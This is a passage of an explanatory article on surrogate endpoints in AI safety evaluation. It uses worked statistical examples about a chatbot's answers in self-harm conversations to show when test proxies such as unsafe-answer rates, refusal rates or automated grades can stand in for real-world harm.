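# Surrogate endpoints in AI safety evaluation: when a proxy measured in testing can stand for harm in deployment

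## Why safety tests measure a proxy instead of harm

A surrogate endpoint is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about. The term comes from medicine. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can record blood pressure within months, but counting strokes might take many years. The US drug regulator, the FDA, accepts the quicker measurement once extensive evidence, usually including clinical trials, shows that it predicts the benefit to patients. According to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

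AI developers make a similar substitution when they test a model before release. They want to know whether the model will hurt people, but they mostly measure its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, is a typical example. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. It computed a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stayed within the company's safety policies. Astra did as well as the older model or better across these evaluations. The rate does not measure whether any users were injured. OpenAI also warns that error rates on prompts chosen for their difficulty do not represent average traffic.

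Any statement about the public has to be inferred from such a result. Testers measure a proxy in one set of conditions, assume that its relation to harm is stable, and draw a conclusion about harm in another set. The conclusion rests mostly on the assumption of stability, which gets little attention. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised test sets) and found that their scoring schemes rarely specify which real-world quantity a score approximates.

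### The terms

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its chatbot with an updated one, and worries about conversations in which the user may be at risk of self-harm. Replacing the model is the *treatment*, X. The *outcome*, Y, is harm to the user after deployment. The *proxy*, Z, is what the company measures in place of the outcome, here whether the model gave an unsafe answer. Even a poor stand-in counts as a proxy, but a proxy is a *surrogate* only if it meets a stated condition under which effects on it support conclusions about effects on the outcome.

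The *test population* is the set of people, prompts and conditions the company uses for its measurements, and the *target population* is the set its conclusion is about. The two can differ widely. For example, the test population might be a thousand scripted conversations graded by another model, while the target population is several million members of the public.

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. In *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), a missing arrow is a claim that no direct influence exists. The simplest diagram for the chatbot is X → Z → Y, where the model (X) affects the answer (Z), and the answer affects whether the user comes to harm (Y). Adding an arrow from X to Y allows for a *direct effect*, which does not pass through the graded answer. For instance, the updated model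 might keep people talking for longer and away from their friends, however safe each reply is.

Diagrams also help with *confounding*, which occurs when two variables move together because they share a cause. Suppose the company offers the updated model to paying subscribers first, and subscribers are in crisis less often than other users. Harm will then be lower among users of the new model even if the update changed nothing. The notation do(x) means setting the treatment to x by intervention, rather than observing that it has that value. In the diagram, do(x) erases every arrow that points into X, so that subscriber status no longer influences which model a person gets. A randomised experiment removes that influence in practice. P(y | x) is the rate of harm among people who happened to use model x, and P(y | do(x)) is the rate that would follow if the company assigned model x to everybody.

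In a laboratory test, the tester chooses the model, so intervening on it, written do(x), takes almost no extra effort. But the tester does not randomise the model's answers. People in the most serious trouble may get more unsafe answers from a model and also come to harm more often, whatever it replies. If so, the association between unsafe answers and harm overstates the effect of the answers.

### Why testers seldom count harm directly

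The most obvious reason is that a developer has to decide whether to release a system before the release can have harmed anyone. Harm is also hard to count afterwards, for much the same reasons as in medicine.

Harm can be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Injuries that follow from a bad reply must be a small fraction of these conversations. Even finding the conversations is difficult. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says this rarity is why it runs structured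 tests on hard cases rather than relying on usage data alone.

Harm can also be diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, someone who withdraws from friends over a year of daily chatbot use can't attribute the change to any single conversation.

It would also be unethical to cause some harms just to measure them. One reason the FDA gives for using surrogates is that a study of the clinical outcome would sometimes be unethical. A trial that gave suicidal people unsafe answers in order to count the injuries would be indefensible. Tests with no human subjects can raise the same problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluating certain dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to carry out tasks involved in weapons development.

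### What a clean test is worth

When harmful outputs are rare, a test that finds none is weaker evidence of safety than intuition suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a tester who runs n adversarial prompts and sees no harmful output. The tester is weighing two hypotheses, "elevated risk", under which the model produces a harmful output at some rate p per prompt, and "acceptable risk", under which the rate is half that.

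If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ under elevated risk and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under acceptable risk. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, by which the tester should multiply their odds that risk is elevated. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that risk is acceptable.

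Suppose a model with elevated risk produces a harmful output with probability p = 1 in 100 on each prompt. Over 138 prompts, it has about a 25% chance of passing without a harmful output, compared with about 50% for a model with acceptable risk. Passing is therefore half as likely if the risk is elevated, which is decent evidence from a short test. A tester who began at even odds would now put the probability of elevated risk at one in three.

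Now suppose p = 1 in 1,000 and the test has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. The riskier model passes 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A tester who thought the model was 50% likely to be the riskier one would lower that to about 44% after a pass. This test uses nearly four times as many prompts as the previous example but provides much less information, because either model would probably pass. Halving the odds takes 1,386 prompts at this rate and 13,862 at 1 in 10,000.

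The 520 clean prompts give a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful outputs. That bound is too loose to be much use for a harm that occurs once in ten thousand prompts. It may also be too low, because test sets often contain families of near-duplicate prompts whose results are correlated. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's rough correction reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones.

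The obvious way to make the test smaller is to count a more common event. An event ten times as frequent needs roughly a tenth as many prompts. Kaur notes that the scoring rule defines the event, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers makes "harm" more frequent and can make a category feasible to test. Choosing harder prompts also raises the count.

Either move adds the assumption that the more common event and the rarer one rise and fall together. A stricter judge may flag many clumsy replies that would never have hurt anyone. A developer can train those away and improve the score without reducing the few dangerous replies. Kaur's own "harm" is already a proxy, since it means a harmful output rather than an injured person.

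Larger samples do not remove the need for such assumptions. A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Kaur observes that, without an assumption connecting test prompts to deployed ones, the result gives no upper bound for deployment. All the failures could come from prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never samples. In medicine, a proxy must likewise predict the outcome before it can stand in for it, a requirement the statistician Ross Prentice formalised in 1989.

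### A worked example

The chatbot can now have some numbers. They are fictitious, and serve only to make the reasoning checkable.

In tests on risky conversations, the current model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time and the updated model 4% of the time. Harm follows 5% of unsafe answers and 0.1% of safe ones, since some people come to harm after a perfectly good reply. Those two percentages are the *link*, the probability of the outcome at each value of the proxy, written P(y | do(x), z). To get the overall rate of harm under a model, multiply each value of the link by how often that kind of answer occurs, and add:

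P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x))

For 100,000 risky conversations the sum comes out as follows.

| | Unsafe answers | Harm after unsafe answers | Harm after safe answers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Updated model | 4,000 | 200 | 96 | 296 |

Harm falls by 50%, from 590 cases to 296, while the proxy improves by 60%. Harm falls less because some cases follow safe answers. The update does not prevent these cases, and it slightly increases their number because there are now more safe answers. So even when the link between proxy and harm is perfectly stable, the two can change by different percentages. Yu and colleagues make a related point about real scores. Cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established what a unit on that scale corresponds to.

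In this example, measuring the proxy also takes far less work than measuring harm. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided). By the same formula, detecting the fall in harm here takes roughly 6,300 conversations per model, each with a real person whom somebody must follow up. Detecting the fall in unsafe answers takes about 220 test conversations per model, which a script can run overnight.

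In 2025, OpenAI tested its previous GPT-5 model and a new one on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders scored the previous model as compliant with desired behaviour 77% of the time and the new one 91% of the time, so undesired answers fell by about 60%, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI counted answers that fell short of its guidelines, but reported no figure for how often such an answer precedes an injury.

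### From test to use, and from use to harm

The figure of 296 depends on two inferences. The first, from test behaviour to deployed behaviour, is that the updated model will give unsafe answers to 4% of risky conversations in deployment because it did so in the test. The second, from deployed behaviour to harm, is that harm will follow those answers, and the safe ones, at the rates in the link. Discussions of evaluation often treat these inferences as one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* treats the connection from evaluation results to real-world behaviour and harms as a single open problem, though evidence for one inference may not support the other.

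The benchmark result is only one of five factors in a rough calculation by Yu and colleagues of the yearly cost of a model's copyright failures. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the benchmark's copyright-related tests. They multiply this rate by the share of real queries that look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards, about 1%, and by 3.6 million queries a year for a medium-sized platform. This gives about 216 failures a year, provided that the model fails as often with real users as it did on the benchmark. They then multiply by the chance that an infringement leads to litigation, about 0.2%, and by average damages of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

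In the chatbot example, an error in either step can raise harm above the prediction by nearly the same amount. If the updated model gives unsafe answers in 8% of deployed conversations instead of 4%, there are 492 cases of harm per 100,000. If the rate stays at 4% but 10% of its unsafe answers lead to harm instead of 5%, there are 496. Logs of deployed conversations would show the first error but not the second, because the share of unsafe answers that lead to harm depends on what happens to people after the conversation ends.

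## What makes a proxy a surrogate

In the chatbot calculation, harm followed 5% of unsafe answers and 0.1% of safe ones, whichever model wrote them. The calculation therefore met the *surrogacy condition*, which requires that, given the proxy, the outcome does not depend on the treatment. In symbols, P(y | do(x), z) is the same for every x. If the condition fails, a company could know exactly how often each model gives unsafe answers and still not know which model hurts more people.

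Correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a proxy a surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give the example of CD4 cells, immune cells that HIV destroys. Several studies have found that AIDS patients whose CD4 count drops tend to die sooner, but the count proved to be of limited value for judging drugs. The count helps predict which patients will die, but a drug can raise it without affecting whatever else was killing the patients with low counts.

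The condition also requires more than mediation. A proxy is a *mediator* if the treatment changes it and that change in turn affects the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes three cases for a cancer drug: the drug's whole effect on survival may pass through the proxy, only part of it may, or the drug may affect the proxy and survival by separate routes. The proxy is a mediator in the first two cases, but an ideal surrogate only in the first. In any of the three cases, a trial could find that the drug improved both the proxy and survival.

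### Prentice's definition

Medical statisticians in the 1980s used the word "surrogate" loosely, and one definition required only that the proxy be "sufficiently well correlated" with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed calling a proxy a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For the chatbot, this would require that the update change the rate of harm if and only if it changes the rate of unsafe answers.

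This definition covers only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. Prentice considered a quantitative requirement but thought a qualitative one would be much easier to apply.

The definition also ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, unsafe answers in testing are at best a surrogate for harm in comparisons between certain kinds of models or safeguards, not for harm in general.

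### The criteria

Researchers can't check the definition directly without knowing the effect on the outcome, so Prentice offered criteria that they can check on data containing both proxy and outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs list four:

- The treatment affects the outcome: P(y | do(x)) differs between treatments.
- The treatment affects the proxy: P(z | do(x)) differs between treatments.
- The proxy predicts the outcome: P(y | z) differs between values of z.
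- The surrogacy condition holds: P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | z).

Prentice's own operational criteria are prediction and the surrogacy condition. When the proxy has only two values, these guarantee the definition, as the chatbot example shows. If the surrogacy condition holds, then

P(harm | do(x)) = 0.1% + (5% − 0.1%) × P(unsafe | do(x))

This gives 0.59% for the current model and 0.296% for the updated one, as before. Two models with the same rate of unsafe answers must cause the same rate of harm. If their rates of unsafe answers differ, their rates of harm must differ too, because the prediction criterion ensures that the bracketed term is not zero.

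The reverse is less clear. A proxy can meet the definition in a particular comparison even when the surrogacy condition fails, although Buyse and Molenberghs call the criteria both necessary and sufficient for a two-valued proxy. Suppose harm follows 0.2% of the updated model's safe answers instead of 0.1%, perhaps because the answers are so comforting that some people stop calling their friends. The update still reduces both unsafe answers and harm, so a test on the proxy leads to the right conclusion, but only by luck. If the updated model had given unsafe answers 10% of the time, like the current one, the proxy would have shown no effect while harm rose from 590 cases to 680.

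The two criteria about the treatment's effects do not follow from the definition, because a treatment that changes neither proxy nor outcome also satisfies the definition. Researchers need these criteria only so that a validation study has effects to examine. Requiring an effect on the outcome is also awkward, since the point of a surrogate is to avoid measuring that effect. Buyse and Molenberghs suggest that relaxing this requirement may be desirable.

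A proxy with three or more values can predict the outcome and meet the surrogacy condition but still fail the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a data set in which the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients in the low, middle and high categories of the proxy, with or without treatment. Of the untreated patients, 10% are in the low category, 60% in the middle and 30% in the high. Of the treated patients, 30% are in the low category, 20% in the middle and 50% in the high. The treatment has changed the proxy by moving some patients from the middle category to the low one and others to the high one, but the effects of these moves on the outcome cancel out, so it occurs in 56% of both groups.

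Prentice had excluded such cases by assuming that changes in the proxy do not exactly cancel out in their effect on average risk. Prentice thought the assumption would usually be harmless, but said that anyone who relies on it needs to know how risk depends on the proxy. Safety graders who sort answers into "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" would need to know this too.

### How hard the surrogacy condition is to meet

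Prentice uses the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For the surrogacy condition to hold, women without such a diagnosis must die of breast cancer at the same rate whether or not they had screening. "Advanced" therefore has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous cancer. Women with the diagnosis must also die at the same rate with or without screening, so the category has to be narrow enough that screening can't change their risk of dying of breast cancer. A definition that meets one requirement may well fail the other.

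The category "unsafe answer" has the same problem. A broad definition covers nearly every reply that could lead to injury, but it groups clumsy phrasing with overdose instructions. If an update removes mostly clumsy phrasing, the remaining unsafe answers will be more dangerous on average. A narrow definition keeps the category uniform but classifies some dangerous replies as safe.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the intervention group did better than the control group on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier damage. A 2024 guideline for medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled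 trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Grading surrogacy

The surrogacy condition is hard to confirm in practice because it requires that the treatment make no difference to the outcome once the proxy is accounted for, and a statistical test can't prove that something makes no difference. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight to macular degeneration. The proxy was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines by one year. Interferon turned out to be harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. After adjustment for the proxy, interferon raised the odds of the outcome by a factor of only 1.44, which was not significantly different from 1 (p = 0.34). The proxy may have captured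 the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the effect the proxy captures, instead of asking whether it captures everything. Their *proportion explained* is

1 − (effect on the outcome after adjusting for the proxy) ÷ (effect on the outcome without adjusting)

If adjusting for the surrogate eliminates the treatment effect, the proportion of the effect explained is 1. Under one proposed criterion, a surrogate is acceptable if the lower confidence limit for this proportion exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

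In the eye trial the proportion was 0.45, even though patients who had lost two lines by six months had 19 times the odds of losing three lines by a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35, too wide to be useful. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, it would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the treatment's effect on the outcome must exceed about four standard errors for the proportion to be reasonably precise, and researchers with evidence that strong about the outcome have little need for a surrogate.

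An interval that extends to 4.35 also shows that the "proportion" is not really a proportion. In the chatbot example, the proportion explained is the predicted fall in harm divided by the actual fall, both in cases per 100,000 conversations. The prediction uses only the proxy and the current model's link between proxy and harm, and it gives a fall of 294 cases, from 590 to 296. The actual fall depends on how harmful the updated model's answers are.

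| Updated model's answers | Harm after unsafe answers | Harm after safe answers | Total harm | Actual fall | "Proportion explained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As harmful as the current model's | 5% | 0.1% | 296 | 294 | 1.0 |
| Safe answers more harmful | 5% | 0.2% | 392 | 198 | 1.5 |
| Safe answers more harmful, unsafe ones less | 2.6% | 0.2% | 296 | 294 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the update prevents 294 cases by giving fewer unsafe answers and causes 96 new ones by making safe answers worse. The proxy therefore "explains" about 150% of the net benefit of 198 cases. The share exceeds 100% whenever the direct effect opposes the effect through the proxy.

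The last row is more worrying, because the proportion is a perfect 1.0 even though the surrogacy condition fails for both kinds of answer. The two failures cancel out only at these rates of unsafe answers. Buyse and Molenberghs warn of a similar problem in regression models, and recommend checking whether the treatment's effect varies with the proxy before adjusting for it.

They propose replacing the proportion with two other quantities. The *relative effect* is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the proxy, both measured as log odds ratios. Researchers can use it to predict an effect on the outcome from an effect on the proxy. The *adjusted association* is the strength of the relation between proxy and outcome among people who received the same treatment. It describes how well the proxy predicts an individual's outcome. In the eye trial, the relative effect was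 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15), and the adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5 (interval 8.9 to 38.8). Even a fairly small trial can therefore show that a proxy predicts individual outcomes well while leaving the relation between the treatment's two effects almost unknown.

For the original chatbot numbers, the relative effect is about 0.71, and it drops to 0.42 if the updated model's safe answers are twice as harmful. Someone who knew only the second figure could not tell that a direct effect caused it, because the first figure is also below 1 even though the proxy in that case is a perfect surrogate. A proxy can also have a relative effect without being related to harm. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that, under mild assumptions, researchers can rescale any single variable that the treatment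 affects so that the treatment's average effect on it equals the average effect on the outcome. If the update makes replies 20% longer, some multiplier will turn that 20% into the observed fall in harm, even if length has nothing to do with harm.

The relative effect is useful only if it stays the same for the next treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs acknowledge this and say that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question when a new treatment works in a substantially different way. They recommend pooling data from several randomised trials, since one trial is rarely large enough.

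### People with equal proxy values may not be comparable

Checking the surrogacy condition or estimating the proportion explained means comparing people who have the same proxy value but received different treatments. That comparison can mislead even in a perfectly randomised trial, because the treatment affects the proxy.

Suppose harm follows 11% of unsafe answers to people in acute crisis and 1% of unsafe answers to everyone else, whichever model gives them. The current model gives 4,000 unsafe answers to people in acute crisis and 6,000 to others, which leads to 440 + 60 = 500 cases of harm, or 5% of its unsafe answers. The developer then trains away most of the failures that are easy to fix. The updated model gives 3,000 unsafe answers to people in acute crisis and 1,000 to others, which leads to 330 + 10 = 340 cases of harm, or 8.5% of its unsafe answers.

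The update has no direct effect, because each person's risk depends only on their own state and the answer they received. But an analyst who compares only the two models' unsafe answers will find that the updated model's are much more dangerous, and may conclude that the update has a harmful direct effect. The difference arises because the users who received unsafe answers are not alike across the two models, even though randomisation made the full groups alike. The same selection could also hide a real direct effect.

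Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call such a comparison a "net effect", a mixture of the treatment's causal effect and differences between the people compared. If the company had recorded who was in acute crisis before the conversation began, it could compare people who started in the same state. Margueritte and colleagues therefore state the surrogacy condition given both the proxy and a set of pre-treatment variables. This requires the analyst to know which variables matter and to have measured them all.

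### Principal surrogates

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different solution in 2002. They classify each person by the two proxy values that person *would* have, one under each treatment. Everyone belongs to one of these groups, called *principal strata*, before the trial starts, and treatment doesn't change anyone's group. Comparing the treatments within a group therefore keeps the benefit of randomisation.

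With two models and two kinds of answer there are four groups. The test results fix only the totals, 10,000 unsafe answers from the current model and 4,000 from the updated one, so the sizes of the groups could lie anywhere between these extremes:

| Answer from current model | Answer from updated model | Update only removes failures | Update fails on entirely different people |
|---|---|---|---|
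| Unsafe | Unsafe | 4,000 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 4,000 |
| Safe | Safe | 90,000 | 86,000 |

Frangakis and Rubin call a proxy a *principal surrogate* if the treatment has no effect on the outcome in any group whose proxy value it leaves unchanged. For example, if the treatment is the choice between two models and the proxy is whether a person gets a safe answer, the choice must not change the rate of harm among people who would get a safe answer from both models, or among people who would get an unsafe answer from both. Gilbert and Hudgens call this property *average causal necessity*, because an effect on the proxy is then necessary for an effect on the outcome. They add *average causal sufficiency*, which requires the treatment to affect the outcome in every group whose proxy value it changes by more than some fixed amount.

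The drawback is that nobody can see who belongs to which group, because each patient in a trial receives one treatment and only the proxy value under that treatment is observed. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome are related in individuals.

Researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. HIV vaccine trials are a favourable case because almost nobody who gets the placebo develops an HIV-specific immune response, so one of the two proxy values is known in advance. Gilbert and Hudgens estimate the other value, how strongly people in the placebo group would have responded to the vaccine, from a characteristic measured before vaccination that predicts it. They also have to assume that this characteristic does not help predict the risk of infection once the response to the vaccine is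 known.

Unlike doctors, AI developers can observe both proxy values, by taking a message that a real user sent to one model and running it through the other as well. Gilbert and Hudgens observe that knowing the missing proxy value would be enough to identify the effects within groups in a trial like theirs. Rerunning a message works for a single reply but not for a long conversation, because the user's next message depends on the reply they got. A model may also answer the same message safely on one run and unsafely on another. The company would still need to know which users came to harm.

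Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects on more basic grounds that principal surrogacy describes only what happened in a study where researchers measured both proxy and outcome. People want surrogates for later situations where they will measure only the proxy. Pearl argues that a simple correlation would be enough if nothing changed between the study and those situations, so a definition of surrogacy has to account for changed conditions. According to Pearl, a proxy can pass the principal surrogacy test and still be useless for prediction under new conditions, and a perfectly robust predictor can fail the test. *Commentary on "principal stratification"*, a reply by researchers on HIV vaccine trials, defends some uses of principal strata but agrees that the quantity these researchers estimate when evaluating surrogates is not of ultimate scientific interest.

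### Pathways and associated effects

Prentice's approach and Frangakis and Rubin's rest on different ideas of how a proxy could be informative. Joffe and Greene described the contrast in 2009, and Weir and Taylor (2022) use it in *Informed decision‐making* to organise the many methods statisticians have since developed.

*Causal-effects* methods combine the treatment's effect on the proxy with the proxy's effect on the outcome. For the chatbot, the company would estimate how far the update reduces unsafe answers, and then how an unsafe answer affects a user. The second step is harder because the company can randomise which model a user gets, but not which answers the model gives, so confounding could bias that estimate. Joffe and Greene put Prentice's criteria in this class.

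*Causal-association* methods use the relationship, if there is one, between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome to predict the next effect on the outcome. The proxy doesn't have to cause the outcome. Complaints don't injure users, but if every past update that halved complaints had also halved injuries, complaints would be a sensible way to judge the next update. This group includes principal surrogacy and methods that estimate the relationship from many trials. The company no longer has to work out what each answer does to a user, but it needs past cases in which somebody measured harm and a reason to think the next update resembles them.

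Clinical researchers tend to want two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Christensen, Ciani and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate endpoints*, ask for a plausible biological pathway and for consistent findings across studies that changes in the proxy go with changes in the outcome. Their example of a successful surrogate is LDL cholesterol in trials of statins. Researchers understand how it contributes to blocked arteries, and many trials have found that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes.

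### Two proxies from AI testing

The *refusal rate*, the share of requests that a model declines, is a common proxy for safety. It is most plausible as a surrogate when the treatment is a filter that blocks some requests and changes nothing else, because such a filter has hardly any way to affect harm except by refusing.

A new model is a different treatment, so Prentice's requirement that a surrogate suit the treatments under comparison matters. If the new model is more capable, its answers to the dangerous requests it accepts may be more useful to an attacker. That would raise the harm per accepted request, a direct effect that the refusal rate doesn't measure. Refusals may also differ between models, and a person in distress may fare worse after a curt refusal than after one that includes a helpline number.

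An overall refusal rate can also mislead because it combines dangerous and harmless requests. Suppose a test contains 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar. The old model refuses 900 of the dangerous requests and 100 of the harmless ones, for a refusal rate of 50%. The new model refuses 850 and 300, for a rate of 57.5%. The new model looks more cautious, but it accepted 150 dangerous requests instead of 100. Reporting separate refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests solves this problem, as recording who was in acute crisis did for the chatbot, but it still leaves out the quality of the answers.

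The other proxy is a language model's grade in place of a human judgement, as when OpenAI used automated graders to compare two GPT-5 models in 2025. Here the outcome is the verdict a human expert would have given, which is itself only a proxy for harm. Suppose that, for both models, the grader flags 90% of the answers an expert would call unsafe and 5% of those an expert would call safe. If experts would call 10% of the current model's answers unsafe and 4% of the updated model's, the grader will flag 13.5% and 8.4%.

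This grader fails the surrogacy condition. An expert would agree with about 67% of its flags on the current model but only 43% on the updated one, because false alarms make up more of the flags when fewer answers are unsafe. Margueritte and colleagues list cases like this, where the recorded variable is an imperfect indicator of the true mediator, among those that are difficult for surrogacy. Yet the grader meets Prentice's definition. The share it flags is 5% plus 0.85 times the share experts would call unsafe, so one changes exactly when the other does. The grader understates the improvement, since the flagged share falls by 38% and the unsafe share by 60%, but anyone who knows the error rates can correct for that.

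The grader fails as a surrogate when its error rates change from one model to the next. Suppose experts would call 10% of the updated model's answers unsafe, the same share as for the current model. But the updated model words its bad advice more politely, and the grader now catches only 60% of it. The share of flagged answers then falls from 13.5% to 10.5%, a drop of 22%, even though the updated model is no safer. The grades alone can't reveal this, so human experts would have to judge a sample of answers from both models, including answers that the grader passed as safe.

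## How a proxy can improve while harm gets worse

A proxy can indicate the wrong direction of change in an outcome, not only the wrong size. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this problem the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy leads to a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur even when the proxy meets Prentice's criteria, is a principal surrogate, or is a "strong" surrogate, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome only through it. This is consistent with the chatbot formula, in which harm always rises and falls with unsafe answers if the surrogacy condition holds. The formula uses the *association* between unsafe answers and harm, while Chen and colleagues consider the *effect* of the proxy on the outcome, and a hidden common cause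 can give the two opposite signs.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, proved that the looser version of the paradox, in which the proxy only has to be associated with better outcomes, can arise in just three ways. The treatment may have a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the proxy. The proxy and the outcome may share a hidden cause. Or the treatment may improve the proxy in some people while the outcome depends on the proxy mainly in others.

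### A direct effect in the wrong direction

In the earlier case of an overly comforting update, harm after safe answers doubled but total harm still fell. Now suppose people rely on the updated chatbot so much that harm after safe answers rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while harm after unsafe answers stays at 5%. As before, the update cuts unsafe answers from 10% to 4%. For 100,000 risky conversations:

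| | Harm after unsafe answers | Harm after safe answers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Updated model | 200 | 480 | 680 |

The update prevents 294 cases by reducing unsafe answers but causes 384 by making safe answers worse, so harm rises by 15% while the proxy improves by 60%. This direct effect on safe answers can be small and still outweigh the benefit, because it applies to 96,000 conversations. About three extra cases per thousand safe answers would cancel the benefit.

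Unsafe answers from the updated model are still ten times as likely as safe ones to precede harm, so checking whether the proxy predicts harm would not reveal the problem.

Counting total harm would reveal the increase, but only with a large sample. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 590 to 680 takes about 96,000 conversations per model, compared with 6,300 for the fall the company expected. Detecting the rise in harm after safe answers alone, from 0.1% to 0.5%, takes only about 2,300 safe conversations per model. A company that follows up any users should therefore record harm separately for each value of the proxy.

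### A hidden common cause

Now suppose that the graders' rules count any frank discussion of suicidal feelings as unsafe, but that frankness helps people in acute crisis. Of those people, 4% come to harm after a frank answer and 6% after a stock reply. For everyone else, the risk is 0.1% either way. Of 100,000 conversations, 10,000 are with people in acute crisis.

The current model gives flagged answers to 6,000 people in crisis and 4,000 others. Harm follows 244 of those 10,000 answers, or 2.4%, and 326 of the 90,000 unflagged answers, or 0.36%. Harm is nearly seven times as common after flagged answers, but in this example the flagged answers don't cause any of it. People in crisis are more likely to get a flagged answer, because they ask the hardest questions, and they are also more likely to come to harm.

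The updated model gives flagged answers to only 2,000 people in crisis and 2,000 others. Harm rises from 570 cases to 650, because 4,000 people in crisis now get a stock reply instead of a frank one. A company that applied the old rates would have predicted a fall to about 445.

If the company randomly assigned users to models and followed up enough of them to count the harm, it would find that harm had risen. This would not correct its estimate of the effect of a flagged answer, because the answers themselves would not be randomised.

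### Effects on different people

The paradox can occur even if unsafe answers make harm more likely for everyone and the company has estimated their average effect correctly. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations are with people in acute crisis. Unsafe answers lead to harm 21% of the time in these conversations and 1% of the time in the rest. Safe answers are followed by harm 0.1% of the time in both groups.

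| | Conversations | Unsafe answers, current model | Unsafe answers, updated model | Harm after an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in acute crisis | 20,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 21% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The current model gives unsafe answers to 10% of each group, so confounding doesn't distort the comparison between safe and unsafe answers. The company correctly finds that harm follows 5% of unsafe answers on average and 0.1% of safe ones. The update again reduces unsafe answers from 10,000 to 4,000. But total harm rises by a quarter, from 590 cases to 736, because the unsafe answers it adds are much more likely to cause harm than the ones it removes.

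*Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes such reversals to unobserved confounders. Harm can rise even when each average effect has the expected sign, because an unrecorded trait, in this case whether the user is in crisis, determines both whose answers change and how much harm an unsafe answer does.

This version is the easiest to detect before release, because the company needs only the proxy data. If testers report the rate of unsafe answers separately for people in crisis, they will find that it rose from 10% to 15%. They can also run the same messages through both models and read the answers that went from safe to unsafe. Both checks require enough test messages from the people most at risk, and testers may not know which trait identifies those people.

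### Conditions that rule the paradox out

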